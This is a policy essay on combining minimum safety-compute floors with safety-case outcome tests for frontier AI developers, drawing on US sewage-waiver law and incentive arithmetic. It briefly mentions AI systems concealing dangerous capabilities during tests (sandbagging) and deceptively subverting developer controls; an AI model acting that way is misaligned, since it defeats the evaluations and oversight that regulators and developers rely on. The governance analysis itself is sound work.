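# Combining minimum-effort rules and outcome tests in AI safety obligations

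## Effort rules, outcome rules and how they can be joined

A government that wants companies to operate more safely can regulate their efforts or the outcomes. It can require a chemical plant to employ a certain number of safety engineers, or it can limit what the plant discharges into the river and let the managers decide on staffing. Governments face the same choice with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and the companies have proposed both kinds of duty. Regulators in older fields such as water pollution and banking have long combined the two. The open question for AI is whether a combined rule would keep the strengths of both or let developers use the loopholes of both.

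An *effort floor* is a rule that a developer must put at least a set amount or share of compute, money or staff into safety work. Compute means processing time on the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. An *outcome requirement* is a rule that a developer must achieve or demonstrate a safety result, by whatever means it chooses. The result might be that a system's risk is below a stated limit.

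Nobody can measure that risk directly, so a developer would normally present a *safety case*, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual lines of argument. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. An *assessor*, either a public body or a licensed third party, accepts or rejects the case, using methods that raise problems of their own. A *false acceptance* occurs when an assessor approves a case for a system that is not safe enough.

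In law, a "safe harbor" is a provision that frees people from a duty or penalty if they meet certain conditions. An *outcome safe harbor* frees a developer from an effort floor if the developer has shown a required safety result.

### Rules on planning, on action and on results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the standard vocabulary for comparing such rules. It sorts them by whether the government intervenes when a company plans, when it acts, or when its actions produce outputs, which include both the goods it sells and side effects such as pollution and injuries. Technology-based regulation applies to the acting stage and specifies equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation applies to the output stage and specifies a result that the company must reach or avoid, but leaves the means open. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage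 and requires the company to study its own hazards and write procedures against them. Some versions also require it to follow those procedures and submit to audits.

Their food safety example shows how management-based rules work. Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat processor must list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point and keep records. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but it can later inspect the records and find the processor in violation if the plan was inadequate or the meat was contaminated.

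An outcome requirement is clearly performance-based, but an effort floor is harder to classify. It applies to the acting stage, like a technology-based rule, but it sets a quantity rather than a method, so a developer under a 20% floor may spend the 20% on anything that counts as safety work. This avoids the usual complaint against technology-based rules, repeated by Coglianese and Lazer, that companies have no reason to look for a better method once a rule prescribes one. It also loses the main reassurance of such rules, that somebody judged the method effective before prescribing it. Safety cases fall partly into two categories, because they aim at a result but the assessor has to rely mostly on a document the developer wrote about its own hazards and controls.

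Coglianese and Lazer also explain when each kind of rule is workable. Performance-based rules need outputs, or good proxies for them, that a government can measure cheaply. Technology-based rules need companies that are similar to one another and a technology that stays fairly stable. Where neither condition holds, they find a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, but warn that companies may write costly plans and then fail to carry them out. Frontier AI fits this situation fairly well, because the technology changes within months and inspectors can't measure the probability of a catastrophe the way they can measure pollution in a river.

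In a footnote that bears directly on effort floors, they treat an output as measurable whenever a regulator can project it accurately from inputs. Their example is carbon dioxide, which a regulator who knows the relevant inputs can project without a detector on the chimney. If a unit of safety compute lowered risk by a known amount, an effort floor would be an outcome requirement measured at a more convenient point. No one has such a conversion rate for AI safety, and this causes most of the difficulty with effort floors.

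### Why neither kind is enough alone

An effort floor is attractive because companies can log their chip use, spending and staff, and an auditor can check it by counting. But a developer can meet the floor with work that does no good, such as rerunning easy experiments on more chips than they need, or with work that belongs under another heading. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, predicts that most research will mix safety with capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful. It expects regulators to struggle to separate the two because companies know much more about their own projects. Even an accurate count of one resource can mislead. When the AI company Anthropic published figures on its own compute in 2026, it cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier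 models, so the compute share does not directly show the overall effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site.

An outcome requirement targets the result people care about and lets developers find the cheapest way to achieve it, but it depends on someone being able to tell whether they have achieved it. Before a catastrophe, an assessor has no past catastrophes from which to compute a rate and must rely on models and tests. Stelling and colleagues note that an AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. Often the limit itself is missing. Of the twelve companies whose safety policies they scored, none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. After a catastrophe, the outcome is easy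 to measure, but it is too late to prevent the harm. The AI Futures Project makes this point about existential risk, where a single failure is irreversible. The threat of a fine is also weak here, because it deters a company only if the company would survive to pay and an authority would survive to collect, and the harm could far exceed anything the company owns.

### Pledges and proposed floors since 2023

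OpenAI made the best-known effort pledge on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that was to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised that 20% of the compute it had already secured would go to the problem over those four years. The pledge set a total but no schedule. Because the total was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would not grow with the company.

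By May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, drew on about six unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The differences are large. If a company's compute doubles every year, 5% of its starting stock is 5% of its compute in the first year but about 0.6% in the fourth.

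OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, and that it continued to uphold it. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives this reading some support. But it also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, which makes it hard to count that existing work towards the 20%. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and one of them disagreed with the others about when the trouble over compute began, so their account is not conclusive. The pledge did not provide for an audited record of compute use, which would have settled the matter.

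A broader call followed in October 2023, a week before governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for a summit on AI safety. In the consensus paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), 24 experts in all, asked for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. VentureBeat reported that they described this level as comparable to the funding for capabilities. They addressed public funders as well as the major technology companies, according to the University of Toronto's *Sheila McIlraith co-authors consensus paper on AI risks and governance*. The one-third is a share of money, whereas OpenAI had promised a share of chips, and "ethical use" covers much that is unrelated to catastrophe, so a company could meet either standard and fall far short of the other.

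In 2026, proposals again focused on compute. The AI Futures Project suggested, as one of several options, that companies spend at least about 25% of their compute on safety research that they would have to publish. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the same minimum, to take effect by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and to rise from there. The index combines many benchmark results into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The comparison is loose because a nuclear operator buys containment buildings and cooling systems whose function engineers understand, while an AI developer would mostly be buying research into problems that nobody has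 solved. ptd admits that 25% is too little but defends it as a precedent and as something companies might accept.

These floors appear to be well above current practice, as far as anyone can tell from outside. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI development. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is one company's own estimate for one week, and its base excludes the compute that serves customers. The share of all compute would be smaller, so a 25% floor on that base would require at least four times as much safety compute, unless the rule also counted safety work outside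 research, such as automatic monitoring of users for misuse.

Much of the 2026 work concerns how to check such numbers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on regular compute reports that independent auditors verify. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

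- The company logs every job with its chip-hours, its owner and, for research, its code and data.
- It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand.
- It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
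- An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Sorting work into safety and capabilities is the weak step. Dean and Larsen judge that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, and estimate that further measures could hold the error to about 6%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, drafted a definition for the same purpose and concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what really improves capabilities. They would therefore rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work. If a regulator used their definition to enforce a safety floor, some genuine safety research would not count towards the floor.

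Dean and Larsen want the audits for a different kind of rule, a ceiling on capabilities work. Its purpose is *pacing*, or deliberately delaying when companies develop AI of a given capability. A ceiling cannot replace a floor, because companies can use the freed compute for anything other than capabilities work. In the worked example in the blog version of their proposal, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to classifiers that screen for misuse and 7 to research outside capabilities.

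No law in force appears to set a minimum level of effort for AI safety, and the laws that come closest require documents. Stelling and colleagues identify two jurisdictions whose rules refer to safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Both are management-based rules, and as Stelling and colleagues describe them, neither requires developers to devote a fixed share of compute, money or staff to safety.

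The Californian law might still give a voluntary floor some force, because a developer that wrote a 20% share into its published framework would presumably risk a fine if it fell short. But few companies make such precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks hedge important decisions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

### Four ways to join them

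A legislature that wants both an effort rule and an outcome rule has to decide how to combine them. A developer satisfies an *either-or rule* by passing one of two tests, and a *both-and rule* only by passing both.

| Join | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver (outcome safe harbor) | The effort floor applies until an assessor accepts the developer's safety case | Either-or |
| Substitute fallback | The outcome requirement applies, but a minimum effort discharges the duty if the developer misses the result or nobody can measure it | Either-or |
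| Standing minimum | The outcome requirement and a minimum effort apply together at all times | Both-and |
| Comply or explain | The developer follows a stated standard or gives its reasons for departing from it | Either-or |

The waiver and the substitute fallback have the same logical form, since either effort or a result is enough to comply, but they start from opposite duties. A waiver releases a developer from a duty of effort if it shows a result, while a substitute fallback accepts effort as an excuse if the developer fails to achieve a required result. A standing minimum requires both, so even a developer with an excellent safety case must do the minimum work, and doing that work does not excuse it from showing the result. The term "standing minimum" sounds much like "substitute fallback", and drafters who use "backstop" loosely could mean either.

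Comply or explain differs from the other entries in the table because the standard a developer departs from can concern either effort or outcomes, and in the simplest version the explanation does not have to convince anyone. Courts can also link effort and outcome by treating a developer's safety work as a defence when someone sues over harm. This defence does not fit the table because it applies after the harm has occurred.

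### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 units of compute a year. The effort floor requires it to devote 20% of this, or 200 units, to safety. Without any rule, it would devote 80 units, because dangerous products lose customers and embarrass their makers. Preparing a safety case takes a further 30 units. All these figures are illustrative.

The floor therefore obliges the developer to find 120 units that it would rather use for something else, which gives it a motive to look for ways around the rule. Each unit of capabilities work that it passes off as safety work lets it keep one of those 120 units. A developer that would have spent 200 units anyway has no such motive, because the floor changes nothing for it.

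The developer can meet the floor by taking compute from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator that limits both how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. If the 120 units come from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If they come from capability research, the capabilities arrive later and safety researchers have more time before each one, but customers also wait longer for better models. Which loss is smaller depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology.

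Gan's simulations also suggest how much a floor could reduce risk if developers did real safety work. Safety research that uses compute diverted from customers, and is concentrated early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the pessimistic calibration and from 25% to 14% in the optimistic one. Fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside in the model, except when safety work also advances capabilities. The model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that lowers later risk. An actual floor would have to get research of that kind from developers who have many reasons to do something else.

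## Waiving an effort floor when a safety case is accepted

In the running example, an outcome safe harbor would give the developer back 120 units of compute a year once the assessor accepted its safety case. The rule needs procedures for granting and revoking this waiver, and small drafting choices in both can create large loopholes.

American water law has had a waiver of this kind for more than four decades. The Clean Water Act requires municipal sewage plants to apply "secondary treatment", which removes at least 85% of the suspended solids and of the organic matter that uses up oxygen in the water. These figures are based on what the technology can achieve, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) filing *Modification of Secondary Treatment Requirements for Discharges into Marine Waters*, so a city has to build the plant whatever the condition of the sea around its outfall.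 Section 301(h) of the Act lets some coastal cities treat their sewage less if they prove that the sea stays healthy, because, EPA explains, waste water can mix widely in oceans and estuaries. The sewage standard differs from an effort floor because it is not a share of spending, but the waiver has the same structure, in that everyone has a costly duty and those who prove a result are excused from most of it.

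### From filing to withdrawal

**Burden of proof.** The floor applies by default, so the burden of proof is on the developer, not the assessor. Section 301(h) of the Clean Water Act works the same way. EPA's *Tentative Decision of the Regional Administrator* (2024) quotes the statute, which requires a city applying for a waiver to demonstrate nine things "to the satisfaction of the Administrator". The burden decides the outcome when the evidence is unclear. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. City of San Diego* (1991) records that leading experts disagreed over whether the outfall from San Diego's Point Loma plant was damaging nearby kelp beds. The judge could not find that it was harmless, so the city lost the point. Evidence about frontier AI is usually weaker than evidence about kelp, so a rule that put the burden on the assessor would release most developers from the floor.

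If the floor lapses while a case is pending, a developer benefits from filing even when its case has no hope of success. A six-month review would save it 60 units whatever the outcome, twice what the case cost, and give it a reason to answer the assessor's questions slowly. If the floor stays in force, a developer with a sound case has to keep spending to meet it while the assessor delays. A credit solves most of this problem. The developer keeps meeting the floor during the review and, if its case is accepted, subtracts the excess from what it owes in later years.

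Assessors miss deadlines, so the rule needs a default outcome for when they do. If silence counts as approval, developers gain by submitting very long safety cases to an understaffed office. If it counts as rejection, an overworked or hostile assessor can block a sound case without giving reasons that a court could review.

Section 301(h) requires EPA's express approval and the state's agreement, and EPA must deny an application if the state's finding is unfavourable. At renewal, however, a waiver has continued without a new approval. Point Loma's permit expired on September 30, 2022, but an administrative extension kept it in force, according to the San Diego Water Board's *Executive Officer Summary Report* (2024). EPA's *CA0107409* (2026) shows that the replacement took effect on May 1, 2026. The old waiver therefore lasted 43 months past its expiry, a period in which AI developers would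 release several generations of models. If the regulator has not made a decision, an AI rule could keep the effort floor in place after a first application and end an existing waiver when it expires, with a right to appeal against delay.

An accepted safety case can remove the effort floor entirely or only lower it. Congress at first set no minimum level of treatment for cities with waivers, but added one in 1987. A waiver now lowers the required removal from 85% to 30%, according to EPA (2024), and does not change the rules on toxic substances, bacteria and nutrients. Keeping a lower floor for AI developers would reduce the reward for a good case, but the developer would still have a safety team if the assessor later changed its mind.

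An AI effort floor covers a company's total compute, whereas a safety case covers one system in a stated setting. If one accepted case lifted the whole floor, a developer could submit a case for its least dangerous model and, once it was accepted, stop safety work on its most dangerous one. A sewage waiver, by contrast, covers only one plant's discharge and the pollutants that the city names. San Diego, for example, asked for relief on solids and organic matter but not on acidity.

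A proportional rule would prevent this. If the model accounts for 40% of the company's compute, accepting its safety case would remove 40% of the floor, or 80 of the 200 units. But the rule would require assigning every experiment and training run to a model, and research on future systems doesn't belong to any existing one. The alternative is to keep the whole floor until the assessor has accepted a case for every system above a set level of capability, including systems used only internally. This is simpler to enforce, although a company with five such systems would need five accepted cases.

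A waiver should end when the safety case no longer describes the system, for example because the system has gained new capabilities. Permits under Section 301(h) last five years, forbid any increase in discharge above the stated volume, and require cities to monitor the effects. EPA can revise its decision if new information emerges.

Five years is too long for AI. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists events that could serve as earlier triggers, such as each doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and the moment before a model receives new tools or starts running significant internal operations. In the draft, these events prompt lighter tests. A waiver rule could suspend the waiver until those tests confirm that the safety case still holds.

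**Incidents.** A serious incident is an obvious reason to end a waiver, but ending it automatically gives developers a motive to hide incidents. California's SB-53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls, within 15 days (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). If every report also cost a developer 120 units a year, the developer would interpret the definition of an incident narrowly in borderline cases. Suspending the waiver, then quickly reviewing the safety case and restoring the waiver if the safety case holds up, would reduce what developers lose by reporting.

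Many safety cases hold only while someone watches for misuse or tests each update. The assessor can make that work a condition of the waiver, as EPA does when it requires programmes to keep toxic substances out of the sewers and monitoring of marine life. Without such conditions, the developer could get its safety case accepted on the basis of a monitoring plan and then cut the monitoring. If the conditions took 40 units a year on top of the 80 that the developer would spend anyway, the waiver would save 80 units instead of 120.

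### When it pays to file

Let *F* be the floor, *v* the effort that the developer would make voluntarily, *c* the cost of preparing a case and *p* the chance that the assessor accepts it. Filing saves *F* − *v* if it succeeds and costs *c* either way. A developer that cares only about compute therefore files when

*p* × (*F* − *v*) > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*F* − *v*).

Consider a floor of 200 units of effort, a developer that would voluntarily put in 80, and a safety case that takes 30 to prepare. Acceptance saves the developer 120 units, so the threshold at which it breaks even on filing is a 30/120, or 25%, chance of acceptance. If its own engineers put the chance at one in three, it expects to gain 10 units by filing.

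The formula includes the chance of acceptance but not whether the system is safe. The two are related only to the extent that the assessor can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Weak cases waste assessors' time, and assessors will mistakenly accept some of them.

Under the formula, the waiver is also most attractive to the developers that least want to do safety work. A developer that would voluntarily spend only 40 units saves 160 and files at any chance of acceptance above 19%, while one that would spend 160 saves 40 and files only above 75%. If a case costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, larger developers also have more reason to file. A developer ten times as large as the one in the example would save 1,200 units and file at any chance above 2.5%.

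Changes to the rule move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the basic rule | Filing pays if the chance of acceptance exceeds |
|---|---|
| None (one-year waiver, floor in force during review) | 25% |
| The waiver lasts five years | 5% |
| The waiver lasts six months | 50% |
| The floor falls to 140 units instead of zero | 50% |
| The floor lapses during a six-month review | 0% |
| Work on the case counts towards the floor | 0% |
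| The developer pays a fee worth 60 units | 75% |
| The developer pays a deposit worth 240 units, returned on acceptance | 75% |

To keep the threshold at 25%, the rule has to exclude work on the safety case from the floor, even though some of that work is useful. If it counted, a rejected developer would have lost nothing by preparing a case, because it had to spend those 30 units on safety anyway. It would be easy to count this work by mistake, since much of it consists of tests that any sensible definition of safety work would include.

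Short waivers discourage weak safety cases but require frequent renewals. Renewal may burden developers with sound cases less than expected, because they can reuse evidence. The EPA reports that renewals usually take less work than first applications.

### Fees, refiling limits and penalties

A fee raises the threshold for everyone, including developers with good cases. With a fee worth 60 units, a developer with a 90% chance of acceptance expects to gain 18 units from filing, down from 78 without the fee. A 240-unit deposit that is forfeited on rejection discourages the same weak cases but leaves that developer with an expected gain of 54 units. The deposit has to grow with the size of the floor, or large companies will ignore it. The assessor should not keep forfeited deposits, since it would then profit from rejecting cases.

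A limit on refiling does little to discourage a first attempt, but it reduces the number of weak cases that eventually succeed. A case with a 30% chance on each of three independent attempts has a 66% chance of being accepted at least once. Developers also learn from each rejection what the assessor wants to read, so a first filing can be useful practice even if it is unlikely to succeed.

Section 301(h) lets a city revise its application once after a tentative denial. EPA notes that cities usually use the revision to correct deficiencies and to change the proposed level of treatment or the location of the outfall. This is a reasonable compromise because the city can improve the plant as well as the application. An AI rule would have to apply the one-revision limit to the underlying system, or a developer could retrain its model slightly, rename it and apply again.

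Penalties for misstatement address a narrower problem, which is developers lying to get a safety case accepted. Suppose a developer has almost no chance of acceptance with honest test results but a 60% chance with false ones. It expects to gain 42 units by lying. If investigators catch one such developer in ten, the penalty has to exceed 420 units to deter the lie, which is more than twice the annual floor. SB-53's fines of up to $1 million can cover false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Kodama and Chen. The law's stricter tier applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Even a much larger penalty would not deter developers from submitting weak cases that contain no false statements, and the 25% threshold encourages many of these.

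Of these remedies, the deposit most directly affects the decision to file a safety case. It still relies on the assessor to reject bad cases more often than good ones. If both were equally likely to be accepted, the deposit would discourage both equally.

### Four decades of sewage waivers

EPA received 208 applications under section 301(h) by the deadline of December 29, 1982, and has since accepted no new applicants except San Diego, which Congress allowed to reapply. By April 2009, 37 plants held waivers or awaited decisions, according to EPA's *Modification of Secondary Treatment Requirements for Discharges into Marine Waters* (2009). By November 2023, the number was 25. These figures suggest that a waiver with demanding conditions and a closed list of applicants can remain an exception. They do not give a success rate, because a city could win a waiver and later build the full plant,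 or withdraw before a decision.

EPA tentatively granted San Diego a waiver for its Point Loma plant in 1981. The city then largely stopped updating its plans for secondary treatment, though the law required it to keep them current. EPA reversed itself in September 1986, and the following February the city council dropped its application and began planning a secondary plant estimated to cost $1.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How San Diego Slipped Into Difficulty*. But the old designs were obsolete, so the city could not build quickly, and it violated the treatment standard every day.

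In 1990 the council tried to revive the waiver. The Los Angeles Times' *S.D. to Seek Waiver to Delay Sewage Plant Upgrade* reported that some officials had hoped the earlier withdrawal would help the city attract federal money for the new plant. In 1991 the judge refused to pause the case for a new application. He found that bacteria from the outfall endangered divers and imposed a $3 million penalty, although the law allowed more than $229 million.

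The city had saved over $300 million in about thirty years by postponing investment across its sewer system, so the penalty was about 1% of the saving. The penalty was lenient partly because EPA and the state had sent the city conflicting messages. An AI safety assessor would face similar difficulties if it granted a waiver, let the developer dismiss its safety researchers and then withdrew the waiver. The developer could not rebuild the team at once, and a court might well excuse some of the delay.

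In November 1993 the plant began discharging at a new point 4.5 miles offshore, about 95 metres down. The next year Congress passed a law that let San Diego reapply on stricter terms than other cities. The city had to remove at least 80% of solids and 58% of oxygen-consuming organic matter, reduce the solids it discharged, and build the capacity to reclaim 45 million gallons of wastewater a day by 2010. EPA found in 2024 that the city had built that capacity.

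The city has long argued that full secondary treatment would be wasteful. In 2002, when the state's Coastal Commission voted 6 to 1 against endorsing an extension of the waiver, city officials said that an upgrade costing billions would remove only 5% more of the solids (Los Angeles Times, 2002). EPA and the state board approved another five years in 2017, provided the city continued a $3 billion water-recycling programme (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. EPA approves plan for San Diego to recycle sewage*, 2017). After general inflation, that is about what the city expected in 1987 to pay for secondary treatment. The waiver seems to have redirected the city's effort more than reduced it, and the new programme will supply the city with drinking water.

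The 2026 renewal exposed another weakness. A city earns the waiver by showing that the sea will meet certain standards despite its discharge, but in 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Water Act does not allow permits to make dischargers responsible for the quality of the receiving water. The San Diego Water Board's *Executive Officer Summary Report* (2026) explains that regulators therefore removed such conditions from Point Loma's permit. They can still limit what leaves the pipe, watch the monitoring results and reopen the permit. An AI statute could avoid this gap by making both the safety result and the developer's promised measures enforceable conditions of the waiver.

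The exception may also become permanent. A bill introduced in February 2025 would let EPA give Point Loma its own permit, with limits on solids and targets for recycled water, according to congress.wiki.

### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a smaller waiver that already applies to frontier developers. Companies that sign the Code must normally bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model. Kodama and Chen note that this requirement does not apply to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", a term the Code defines in an appendix. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Code in August 2026.

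METR's draft framework, which draws mainly on the Code, shows how a developer might apply the provision. The developer repeats its full risk assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, but can skip the repeat for a model that is similarly safe or safer for each identified risk. It still does the full assessment before release, and again whenever the model's capabilities or other relevant features change materially. Under the draft, the developer judges whether a model is similarly safe or safer as part of its own risk assessment.

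The provision has some advantages over a company-wide waiver. It covers one model and requires a separate test for each risk, so a model that poses less cyber security risk than its predecessor but more biological risk does not qualify. Comparing two models is also easier than judging the absolute risk of one. An evaluator can sometimes tell that a model does no better than its predecessor on any relevant test, even if they can't say how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

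Small increases in risk can accumulate if each model only has to resemble the one before it. If every comparison missed a 5% rise in risk, the tenth successor would be 63% riskier than the original. Comparing each new model with one that went through the full assessment would prevent most of this. The release from full assessment also removes the outside evaluator, who would be best placed to notice if the developer had misapplied the release. A sewage waiver, by contrast, requires the city to monitor the sea more closely in return for treating its sewage less.

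Developers also gain less from the Code's provision, which spares them some repeated assessment and outside evaluation, than they would from waiving an effort floor, which could free 12% of the example developer's total compute. They therefore have less reason to stretch the definition under the Code, and experience with it may be a poor guide to how they would behave with more to gain.

### Rewarding results and paying for shared research

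The best argument for the waiver is that it gives developers a reason to care whether their safety work succeeds. A plain floor doesn't, because useless work counts towards it as much as useful work. Under the waiver, each percentage point added to the chance of acceptance is worth 1.2 units a year, so a developer has a reason to spend its 200 units on work that makes its systems demonstrably safer. But it may also spend them on work that merely impresses the assessor, so the benefit depends on how well the assessor judges.

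The waiver also spares developers from spending 120 more units when that would add little safety, either because their systems can do little harm or because they have already done the safety work. Once regulators have released a developer completely, they no longer need to sort its projects into safety and capabilities.

The main objection to waiving the floor is that the floor also supports research with wider benefits. Some safety work makes one product safer, such as testing its resistance to misuse. Other work produces methods that every developer can use, including on future systems. A safety case can show that the first kind of work is complete for one system, but it does not address the second kind.

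Companies have little incentive to fund the second kind on their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this is because safety research has high upfront costs and much of its benefit spills over to others. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that the race for market share distorts how developers divide their research spending.

Suppose there are five developers, and each unit of general safety research costs 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of them. The group gains 1.5 from each unit, but the developer that funds it gains only 0.3 and so would not do the research voluntarily. A floor can make all five contribute. If a waiver then lets one of them stop, that developer saves 1 and loses 0.3 for each unit it cuts, while the other four together lose 1.2, which is not counted in a safety case about the developer's own system.

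This problem is much milder under Section 301(h). Sewage treatment mainly protects the water that receives the discharge, so measurements near the outfall capture most of what is lost when treatment is waived. One of the nine criteria also requires that the waiver impose no additional requirements on other sources of pollution. An AI developer could hardly meet an equivalent test, because the research it skipped would leave more for everyone else to do.

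The strength of the objection depends on how much useful research the floor actually produces. Developers might meet the floor with work on their own products, or keep useful results secret, and the public would then lose little from a waiver. The AI Futures Project's proposal addresses the secrecy by requiring publication. Without that requirement, a legislature would be defending the floor for benefits it had not secured.

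One compromise is to waive only part of the floor. If 50 of the 120 extra units would have gone to general research, an accepted case could release the developer from the other 70, and filing would be worthwhile if the chance of acceptance were above 43%. Separating general research from the other required work inside a company would be as hard as separating safety from capabilities. The developer could instead give the 50 units to outside safety researchers, and an auditor could check the transfer by counting chip-hours.

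## Judging a safety case, and the cost of accepting a bad one

Deposits and fees rely on the assessor's judgment of safety cases. Nobody has measured how often an assessor of frontier AI would judge correctly, and most of the indirect evidence is discouraging.

### What the assessor has to decide

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The objectives contain both a claim and a level of allowed risk, so an assessor has five things to judge. They sketch a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training:

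- **Claim:** the model does not pose an unacceptable risk in the setting described.
- **Risk allowed:** less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.
- **Setting:** anyone with a free account can use the model on the developer's servers, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The case allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.
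- **Argument:** the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a list of dangerous capability levels.
- **Evidence:** a report identifying the risks, the expert consultation that set the capability levels, test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-future models. It can fail in several ways. The test results might be accurate but irrelevant if someone could cause a disaster with help that the tests did not measure. The argument might be sound while the model runs on the developer's servers, but fail once somebody steals the model and runs it without the monitoring.

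The risk limit also causes a problem because no one can check it by observation. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes such an event less than once in ten million years, an assessor would need about 30 million years of disaster-free operation. The figure therefore has to come from reasoning, and doubts about each step accumulate. If an argument needs five independent steps, an assessor who is 95% sure of each can be only 77% sure of the conclusion.

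Setting the limit is also a political decision, since it determines how much danger the public has to accept. If the statute does not set a limit, the developer will propose one and the assessor will have to negotiate.

### How many accepted cases are unsound

Suppose developers file 100 safety cases, of which 40 are sound. If the assessor accepts 90% of the sound cases and 20% of the unsound ones, it accepts 36 sound cases and 12 unsound ones. So 25% of the accepted cases are unsound, even though the assessor rejects 80% of the unsound cases.

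In general, if *s* is the share of filed cases that are sound, *a* the share of sound cases that the assessor accepts and *f* the share of unsound cases that it accepts, then

unsound share of accepted cases = (1 − *s*) × *f* / [(1 − *s*) × *f* + *s* × *a*].

| Sound share of filed cases | Sound cases accepted | Unsound cases accepted | Unsound share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 20% | 25% |
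| 20% | 90% | 20% | 47% |
| 40% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 18% |
| 40% | 60% | 5% | 11% |

The assessor is equally good in both rows. Only the filers differ, because a waiver worth much more than the cost of filing attracts weak cases. Even if an assessor has a good record, its approvals could therefore become much less reliable soon after a legislature attached a large reward to them.

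In the last row, the assessor has cut false acceptances by becoming stricter with all cases. It now rejects 16 of the 40 sound ones, which penalizes their developers and gives them less reason to do the work that makes a case sound.

The harm from a false acceptance depends on what acceptance gives the developer. In the running example, the waiver frees 120 units of compute for each accepted case. With the figures in the first row, it frees 4,320 units at developers with sound cases and 1,440 at developers whose systems still need the work. The waiver is worthwhile only if losing a unit of safety work on an unsafe system does less than three times as much harm as freeing a unit elsewhere does good. This break-even ratio falls to about 1.1 in the second row and rises to 12 in the third. If acceptance also allowed the developer to release the system, the harm from a mistake could far outweigh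 the value of any compute freed.

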